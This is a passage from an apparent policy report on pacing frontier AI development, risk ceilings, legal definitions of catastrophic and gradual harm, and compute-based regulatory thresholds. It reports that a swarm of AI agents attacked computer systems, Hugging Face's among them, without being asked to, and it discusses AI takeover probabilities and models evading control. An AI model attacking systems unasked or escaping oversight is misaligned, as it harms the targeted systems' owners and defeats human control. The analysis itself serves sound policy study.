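The calculations so far assume that a government decides only once. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed a government's choice of whether to develop a wild area. If it leaves the area alone, it can still build there later, but if it builds, it cannot bring the wilderness back. When the government expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Economists call the value of that chance option value, and it counts against building now even if the government has no particular dislike of risk.

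Suppose a new AI technology has a 10% chance of being harmful. If it is safe, it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. If it is harmful, it causes a loss of 150 once anyone deploys it, and withdrawing it does not reduce the loss.

- Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 = 3.
- Waiting one period is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the wait reveals the truth, because the government then deploys the technology only if it is safe.
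- Waiting is worth 0 if it reveals nothing. With one period of benefits left, deploying would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6, so the government would do better never to deploy.

If the chance of learning the truth is q, waiting is worth 9q. That exceeds 3 only when q is greater than one third.

The result depends on the damage being irreversible. If the government could withdraw the technology quickly enough to limit the damage to 15, deploying now would be worth 16.5, more than even a fully informative wait. The result also depends on the 10% chance of harm. At 5%, deploying now is worth 11.5 and a fully informative wait only 9.5, so someone who doesn't know which of the two probabilities is right can't tell whether waiting is better.

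Some harms appear only when people use a technology, so a government learns nothing about them by waiting. A small trial may be better. Suppose the government allows a tenth of full deployment in the first period, the gains and damage are also a tenth as large, and the trial reveals whether the technology is harmful. The plan is worth 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 15 = 8.4, almost as much as a fully informative wait. But this works only if the damage shrinks with the scale of the trial, which it would not if the trial gave someone the chance to steal the model's weights.

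### How fast to deploy when learning takes time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, applies this kind of model to a whole economy. It assumes that society learns about the dangers simply as time passes. Industries adopt the technology one at a time, and some could not easily switch back after a disaster. The best policy in the model is to adopt gradually, then faster as people grow more confident because no disaster has occurred. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is more to lose from adopting too soon.

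*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies how to regulate a company that learns about its technology in private, when the regulator does not know what the company will learn or how quickly. It looks for the rule with the best worst-case outcome, which is maximin applied to what the company might learn. A steady tax on research does badly because, in the worst case, the company sees no disaster, becomes slightly more optimistic, and continues past the point where society would want it to stop. A better rule charges a fixed fee and lets the company experiment freely up to a hard limit, which the regulator can move as it learns more itself.

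That model covers learning from development and use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, add learning from the passage of time, and find that the best guarantee comes from a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. If the company scales up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company holds back, it has either learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open in case it later does. Their model assumes that the company gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does, so whenever the company prefers caution, society benefits too. The cap therefore never does worse than direct control by the regulator, and no rule can guarantee more, since the company might know nothing that the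 regulator doesn't.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This matters for AI because companies might expect a government to give in once a valuable model is ready. But the guarantee covers only uncertainty about what the company knows and wants. To choose its own preferred speed, the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful, and AI experts disagree widely about that probability.

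### The 2026 proposals to pace AI

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Pacing means controlling how fast the most capable models improve. The employees thought AI systems would soon be able to do AI research without people, which could speed up progress a lot. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a response from the think tank IFP, finds evidence of rapid progress towards such automation. It expresses less confidence about how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be, but recommends some preparation anyway.

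In September, Anthropic's chief executive also argued for slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up the development of more AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including Hugging Face's. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now considers models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the worked example, he believes that q has risen enough to make waiting worthwhile, though he gives no estimate of it.

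Amodei wants companies to keep training models rather than halt, but to take longer to make them safe and have outside evaluators check their work. He also asks the US government to help competitors coordinate on safety without breaking competition law. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, Constantin (2026) points out that much of what Amodei describes has been binding in the EU since August 2025.

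In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a law that would include a speed limit on AI systems that build their successors. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimated that this would delay full automation of AI research by only about two months.

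Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had proposed stricter measures in August. One of the four options is to cap the existential risk from each company, for example at 1% a month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk. In the paper's example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to beating top experts at almost everything, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way is 75%. Lifland and colleagues think regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Spread over three companies and 18 months, 40% is a little under 1% per company per month.

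If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%. Lifland and colleagues themselves call the threshold "enormously high" and compare it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They chose it as a level the United States might be able to reach on its own.

### Can a regulator limit both risk and delay?

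A cap on risk may conflict with the need to stay ahead of a rival. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when a regulator can promise both a monthly cap on risk and a limit on delay. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research to make its models more capable, and safety research. Some of the danger comes from each month of operating a model, and the rest from each step to a stronger one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

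monthly hazard = (danger of operating the current model + danger of each step × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 4.9% in total. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan then finds the least productive safety research that could meet both limits:

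1. With no safety research, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Getting below the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings.
2. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's figures imply, and the company spends all its computing power on it, each halving takes 2.9 months. That makes about 17.2 months.
3. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 more, so the company has 30 months.
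4. If safety research is less than 17.2 / 30 = 0.57 times as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits.

This is a bare minimum, because a company that spent everything on safety would never build the final model. Gan therefore tests a "learn-then-replay" policy, in which the company does only safety research for a year and then follows its original development path. Computing power doubles every six months in Gan's model, so by then the same development takes 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. This policy meets both limits if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

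| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out (1 = assumed level) | Can it promise both limits? | Loss of AI services over five years | Risk of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | Yes, with a cheaper version of the policy | 4.1% | 8% |

Giving up 13% of five years' services would cut the risk from 75% at full speed to 8%, which looks well worth doing. Customers would find it less attractive at first, because they would get no services for 30 months.

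Gan took the 18 months, the 75%, the 40% and the year of acceptable delay from the judgments of one group, the AI Futures Project, and chose several other values for illustration. Many people think the danger is much smaller, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. At those lower figures, the 0.57 and 0.69 thresholds stay the same if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion, but the same sacrifice removes much less risk. The policy also depends on lessons from early models helping to protect later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as models become more capable, learn-then-replay fails even at the assumed productivity.

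The monthly ceiling limits total risk less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The risk under learn-then-replay is only 8% because the hazard is well below the ceiling for most of that time.

Slowing down can even increase the danger. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development may just mean more months of operating risky models. In that case, Gan's model shows the risk of catastrophe rising by 5.4 percentage points when most computing power is reserved for customers and safety research. It rises by 16.8 points when researchers must use models that are 21 months old, which is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period.

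The model also gives some support to Amodei's view that slowing down too early teaches little. Under Gan's standard assumptions, pausing at the start is best. But if safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to begin a one-year pause is about nine months in. The gain from waiting is small, with a 27% risk after the later pause compared with 30% after an immediate one.

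### Lost benefits, rivals and a hazard nobody can measure

Delay causes losses that Gan's figures for lost services only partly include. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he calls stopping or pausing its development "infeasible and undesirable". Under ordinary discounting, delaying a lasting stream of benefits by one year reduces its present value by about 3% at a 3% rate and 6.5% at 7%. That loss is small compared with the benefit of a large reduction in the risk of catastrophe, if the delay achieves one. But the delay is also irreversible for anyone who dies that year waiting for a cure.

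A temporary stop might also last much longer than anyone intended. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is unlikely, because people would not forget about a technology as valuable as AI. She also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. She is probably right that a permanent stop is unlikely, but the long slump in reactor construction after Chernobyl suggests that a useful technology can stay out of favour for decades.

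Rivals limit how long any one country can wait. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead over China at four to eight months. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. If that estimate is too high, a slowdown could give a less careful developer the lead, and the United States might not get it back. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and later resume from a worse position. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts that this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any national lead could last, and so would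 probably require an international agreement.

The hardest problem for a ceiling is that nobody can yet measure the hazard. The AI Futures Project's own members now argue against relying on such measurements. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a closely related plan, under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe or stop development. Westover writes that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgment under heavy pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. A check at deployment could also come too late, since thieves can steal an unreleased model.

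Other members of the group prefer to limit a quantity that auditors could check much more easily than a probability of catastrophe. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. But a cap controls only the delay, and in Gan's model the remaining risk depends on what safety research achieves in the meantime.

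Larsen and Dean think one year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. IFP recommends starting on this before any slowdown, by working with China on ways to verify an agreement. It describes the aim as creating "option value", meaning that governments could slow AI down later without having to decide now whether to do so.

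## Sudden and gradual harms in legal definitions

Before setting speed limits or risk ceilings, a government has to decide which harms it wants to prevent. A law sets out that decision in its definitions. Companies have to look for, plan for and report harms that fit the definition, but they can comply fully while other harms grow. US state laws on frontier models define catastrophic risk as a sudden event with a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. The EU's definition of systemic risk can also cover slow harms, but companies largely decide for themselves whether a particular one counts.

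### Catastrophic risk in US state laws

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a certain kind of disaster. The disaster must meet three conditions:

- It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.
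- The model causes it in one of three ways. It may give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may act without meaningful human oversight and carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.
- All the casualties or damage arise from a single incident.

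The law excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Most of the law's duties depend on this definition. The largest developers must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, summarize their assessments of those risks when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of those risks from internal use of their models. The law does not require them to assess other harms.

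The single-incident condition is hard to apply because SB 53 does not explain what makes a series of events one incident. If a model acting on its own stole $500 from each of three million people over a year, the losses would total $1.5 billion, and theft is on the list of causes. But a developer could argue that these were three million small thefts rather than one incident.

The oversight condition leaves another gap because it may exclude attacks that a person directs. If a criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital network, the attack has a human supervisor, so it may not count as a listed cause, no matter how many patients die. A prosecutor might argue that the supervision was not "meaningful" once the software was running.

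There are good reasons for a narrow definition. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it gives useful advice on nerve agents, but no test will show how it will affect employment over a decade. In its findings, the legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the concerns. Labour departments and consumer agencies already deal with many slower harms, and this division of work is sensible as long as some other body is actually monitoring them.

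New York's definition initially differed from California's. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the whole text. The new definition, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), takes effect in January 2027 and matches California's almost word for word.

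The remaining differences are procedural. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations and a disclosure statement that large developers must file every two years. New York's new oversight office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. It might use this power to require information about slower harms, though a company could object that the law is about catastrophic risk.

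Illinois used the same definition in an engrossed version of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the other two. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, but the auditors will check how companies handle the same short list of disasters.

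Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This yearly review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so it covers which companies the law applies to but not which harms.

### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale from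 the model to the products that other companies build on it. The definition contains no casualty figure or list of causes, and it does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act gives harm to democratic processes and to economic security as examples of systemic risks from general-purpose AI models, and both kinds of harm can happen gradually. The recital guides how the Act is interpreted but creates no duties.

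The condition about capabilities is more restrictive than it sounds. If employers replace staff with cheap models that are two years behind the best ones, a developer can argue that the job losses are not specific to the most advanced models. Even if only the best model had the relevant ability when the losses began, many models may have it by the time anyone has counted them.

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), named for the part of the Commission that supervises these models, turns the definition into a procedure for the companies that sign it. They must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as:

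- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. They list possible risks under the five broad types of harm in the Act's definition, using examples that include concentration of power and risks to economic security, democratic processes and public mental health. They consider what they know about the model and similar ones, and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. They then analyse the nature and sources of each risk on the list and decide which are systemic.

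For that analysis, the Code lists six characteristics that count towards calling a risk systemic. Three fit gradual harms fairly well: the risk grows with the model's reach, sets off other risks, or is difficult to reverse. A fourth, that the risk grows with the model's abilities, could fit either kind. The other two, that the harm happens fast and that a few people or events can cause a disproportionate amount of it, fit an attack much better than a trend. None of the six is required, so a slow harm can still qualify. But a company that would rather not study unemployment could use them to give a plausible reason for leaving it out, and the Code also gives companies more freedom to decide how much of an unlisted risk is acceptable.

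### Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. Decisive risks are the familiar kind, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes extinction or permanent collapse. Accumulative risks build up from many smaller disruptions that interact and weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. Kasirzadeh's scenario combines problems that would not be catastrophic alone: manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance and lost trust, economic instability and violations of rights.

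An accumulative catastrophe may still end with a sudden event. If a society collapses because of a cyberattack it would have survived 20 years earlier, investigators using a single-incident definition would examine the attack but might never ask why the society had become so fragile.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slow catastrophe that may not need a final shock. Roughly, the argument runs as follows:

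1. Economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because people vote, buy and protest, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human workers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of these roles.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to make the substitution, even if many of the people involved would prefer not to.
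4. As institutions come to need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and voting and buying will also lose force.
5. The effects will reinforce one another. For instance, companies that earn their money without workers can use it to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People could in the end lose their influence permanently, without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in ability.

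Governments funded mainly by oil are a partial precedent for the fourth step. A state that doesn't need to tax its citizens' work can often ignore them. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, so the effect is not inevitable.

Critics of the argument can respond that earlier waves of automation displaced many workers and still left most people richer, and that people may keep an advantage in work where customers want a human. They can add that democracies look after many people who do no paid work, such as pensioners. But the precedents of automation and support for pensioners come from economies that still depended on human labour overall. Pensioners can vote, but they also live among workers whom the state needs.

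A more serious objection is that people could use AI to defend themselves. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, a citizen could have an excellent lawyer, adviser and lobbyist at almost no cost, and voters could notice the trend and tax or restrict it. Kulveit and colleagues think reliable AI would not be enough, because even if each system did what its owner wanted, competition between owners could produce a result that few people wanted. This is possible, and pollution often works this way, but governments have also reduced many kinds of pollution. The weakest part of the argument is therefore the step from declining influence to permanent loss.

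The argument matters for law even if it is wrong about the final outcome. The early stages it describes would consist of lawful decisions to buy software rather than hire people, and no catastrophic-risk statute covers those decisions.

### Three cases

Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model's expert advice to make a chemical weapon and kills 60 people. All three state laws cover this because the deaths exceed 50, they come from one incident, and help with a chemical weapon is a listed cause. The developer should have addressed the risk in its framework, and after the attack it must report a "critical safety incident". The only likely dispute is whether the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. New York's earlier text would have covered the attack only if it had also seriously injured at least 40 people or caused enough damage. In the EU, chemical threats are one of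 the Code's four fixed risks, and even one death makes the event a "serious incident".

If AI eliminated two million jobs over ten years, the state laws would not cover the losses, for three reasons. Nobody would be killed or injured in the required way, and a lost job is not ordinarily lost property; there would be no single incident; and replacing workers is not a listed cause. Under the Code, a company could identify the losses as a risk to economic security or to society as a whole, but only if it first concluded that they were specific to the most advanced models. The losses would not be a serious incident, because that definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

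In the third case, a welfare agency gradually hands its decisions to AI. Experienced officials retire, their successors approve whatever the software recommends, and after 15 years nobody can run the agency without it. The state laws refer to a model "evading" control, but here the officials gave control away. Under the Code, loss of control mainly means that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model. The agency could still shut its system down at any time, although it would be unable to pay benefits the next day if it did.

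EU law would still cover parts of this case. A company could list it as a risk to society or to democratic processes. If the software wrongly cut off someone's benefits in breach of rights protected by EU law, that could be a serious incident. Once the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses apply, agencies will have to assign trained people who can oversee and override such systems. These rules address the problem most directly, but they apply to each system separately, so an agency could name a trained supervisor for every system and still lose the ability to do the work itself.

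| Case | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack kills 60 people | Covered: weapon assistance, more than 50 casualties, one incident | Covered: fixed risk in the Code; serious incident under the Act |
| Two million jobs lost over ten years | Not covered | Possibly, if the company identifies a risk to economic security or society |
| Welfare agency loses skill and control | Not covered | Partly: other systemic risks, breaches of individual rights, oversight rules for high-risk uses |

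### Why gradual harms rarely set off a trigger

A legal trigger needs an observable condition, and a gradual harm often has no date on which one appears. The same problem affects public statistics. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which collects media reports, recorded about 2,700 in 2024 and 4,600 in 2025. A fraud or a crash makes the news, but a profession loses its skills gradually, with no single event to report.

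Gradual harms also have many causes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, cites a Bank of Korea study of youth employment. Between June 2022 and June 2026, the number of South Koreans aged 15 to 29 in work fell by 285,000, and 94% of that loss was in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries.

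You would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff, but employers were also changing how they hired, and the study could not separate AI's effect from other causes. A law that took effect after 200,000 job losses "caused by AI" would have led to years of argument about whether the condition had been met. Counting losses from any cause would make the law easy to apply, but ordinary recessions would also trigger it.

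A rule that measures change from year to year can also miss gradual harm, because its baseline moves. Suppose officials' ability to handle cases without software falls by 2% a year, and a regulator must act if it falls by more than 5% in a year. The regulator never has to act, although after ten years the officials are 18% worse. Comparing each year with a fixed starting point would reveal the cumulative decline. But over ten years the work will change, and some of the lost skills may no longer be worth having, as happened with mental arithmetic after calculators.

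Comparison groups also disappear as AI use spreads. Qiao and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them answers. After losing access to the tutor, these students scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI tools. Researchers could measure the loss only because some students had not used AI. Once every school or welfare office uses it, there will be no comparison group, so the best time to measure a gradual harm is before it looks serious.

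### Counting job losses and watching for slow change

Job losses are the gradual harm that lawmakers have tried hardest to count. In March 2025, New York began asking employers who give the state legal notice of large layoffs whether AI or other automation was a reason. No employer said yes in the first months. Those answers may have been true, but a company has little to gain from admitting that automation led to layoffs. The notices also cover only layoffs, so they miss firms that stop hiring graduates. The Korean figures suggest that much of the effect could come from such hiring cuts.

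In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require listed companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. The Department of Labor would publish the results. Companies would decide for themselves which changes AI had caused, and some might blame it for cuts they would have made anyway, because investors would rather hear about automation than falling sales.

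Neither measure imposes restrictions when the numbers rise, but both are useful because a government that later wants to act will need several years of figures collected in the same way.

Qiao and colleagues recommend this kind of approach more generally. They sort AI risks by urgency and by how wide, lasting and reversible the consequences could be. They recommend tests before release and a means of shutting the system down for dangers that are urgent and hard to reverse, and long-term monitoring for harms that are wide but build up slowly. Governments would track the effects on different occupations and groups, and adjust training, teaching and support for people changing jobs. Britain similarly analyses "chronic" risks separately from the emergencies in its National Risk Register.

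Monitoring suits harms that nobody can yet attribute or predict, and it wastes few resources if they turn out to be minor. But Qiao and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for moving a risk from one group to another, so a bad trend would not oblige anyone to respond. They also assign slow harms to monitoring because they assume there will be plenty of time to intervene. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that time could run out while the harm still looks mild, because the people who would need to object would already have lost much of their influence.

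## Triggers based on training compute and revenue

A law that defines a harm must also specify which companies must guard against it. Regulators cannot test every AI model to find the dangerous ones, and a duty on all developers would burden thousands of small firms whose products could never cause a catastrophe. Most laws on frontier models therefore use training compute as a trigger, an observable condition that imposes a legal duty when it is met. The threshold, the value at which the trigger takes effect, is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California, New York and South Korea. The California and New York laws also include a test based on revenue.

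### Why regulators count computation

Developers can calculate training compute from numbers they already have. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that training compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure, so a law needs one threshold instead of two. Companies also know the figure early. Recital 112 of the AI Act, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, notes that they have to allocate computing resources before training starts, whereas they can test a model's abilities only once it exists.

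The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

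6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is well over the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is almost exactly this size, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The formula covers only the main training run, but according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A company just below the threshold may therefore cross it months later.

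Compute is useful to regulators because models trained with more of it have generally done better on tests. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls compute "a useful proxy" for capability. The Commission considers it "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now, according to its guidelines.

### How the EU classifies a model

The procedure starts with a presumption. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk. After that:

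1. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it. For a well-planned training run, this can be before training begins.
2. The provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets the standard: "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risks.
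3. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they count from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider therefore can't use an objection to buy time.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what it must consider, including the training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.
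5. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a designation by sending a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* page requires the panel to describe the facts and give its reasons, and the implementing rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, call for the support of at least a simple majority of its members.

The European Commission must publish a list of the models it has classified, leaving out trade secrets. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, though the European Parliament and the member states may object. The Commission says that most other changes to the Act need new legislation.

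Because training compute is a poor proxy, steps 4 and 5 let EU officials consider more than the compute figure, but only after somebody has noticed the model and gathered evidence about it. If a model is above the compute threshold, the company itself has to notify officials.

### Revenue tests in the United States

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that trains such a model must report critical safety incidents and publish some basic information when it releases the model. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's law uses the same two thresholds from January 2027, and Illinois modelled its law on California's and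 New York's.

The vetoed SB 1047 paired the same compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. Training cost is another measure of the model, and it falls as chips become cheaper. Replacing it with revenue made the second test a measure of whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and a safety team, and better algorithms do not make that test obsolete.

However, revenue has very little to do with danger. A startup with $5 billion from investors and no sales yet could train the most capable model in the world and still avoid the heavier duties. Because a company must meet both tests, the revenue test can only exempt companies that the compute test would have covered. California cannot designate a model below the threshold, as the EU can, and only the legislature can change the figures.

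South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also has a compute threshold for its safety duties. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so ministers can change it without going back to parliament.

The other thresholds are ten times higher than the EU's, but developers appear to have reached them only about two years later. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model over 10^25, in March 2023, and xAI's Grok-3 was the first that Epoch estimated to be over 10^26, in February 2025. In May 2025, Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would be over the higher threshold by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

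### How many models have passed 10^25

| Date | Models over 10^25 FLOP | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | GPT-4 |
| 2024 | About two more a month | Newly announced models |
| June 2025 | More than 30 | Publicly announced models |
| Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | Publicly disclosed models, without separate entries for variants |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 103 to 306 | Foundation models, meaning large models that others can build on |

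The figures for 2023 to June 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the forecast from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. The 33 models are on a separate Epoch list that ends in mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. Epoch believes the 22 possible additions are below the threshold but can't confidently rule them out.

Published counts for spring 2026 conflict. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), a news brief citing Epoch as its source, reported that the number of models over the threshold had jumped from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. Developers did not finish that many models in that time, so the jump probably reflects a change of definition. The count of 12 may have covered only "notable" models, Epoch's label for models that are widely used, highly cited, historically important or better than anything before them. The higher count looks like Epoch's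 tally of all publicly announced models over the threshold, which had already passed 30 in June 2025. Neither count is a good measure of how many models were over the threshold in spring 2026.

Outsiders can't tell exactly which models are over the threshold. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch often infers compute from test scores, and in its own checks these inferences were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimates 1.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. If this is too high by the same factor, the true figure is 0.7 × 10^25, and the presumption would not apply. The EU therefore depends on companies to report their own figures.

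Only 12 developers made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and Mistral, in France, is the only one based in the EU. Each company does much of the compliance work only once, such as setting up a safety team and a procedure for reporting incidents, so tripling the number of models would not necessarily triple the burden on industry. It would add more to the work of the AI Office, which has to consider each notification.

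### Harmless models above the threshold, capable ones below

Some models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are now far behind the frontier. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Many developers have since surpassed it, but a company that trained an equally capable model with that much compute today would still have to notify the Commission. Epoch's list also includes a model from the oil company Aramco, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider in this position can contest the classification, and if it loses, its obligations are mainly testing, security and paperwork.

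Narrow models are less of a problem because the 10^25 FLOP rule applies only to general-purpose models, so it would not cover even a very large chess program. The Commission's guidelines use a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, but they give examples of models that pass it and still do not qualify, such as one that only transcribes speech.

The same exemption is more worrying in biology. Epoch looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none. A specialised model that designs proteins or viruses could help an expert attacker more than a chatbot could, but it may be trained with too little compute to reach the threshold and be too narrow to count as general-purpose.

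General-purpose models can also be highly capable with less compute, for several reasons.

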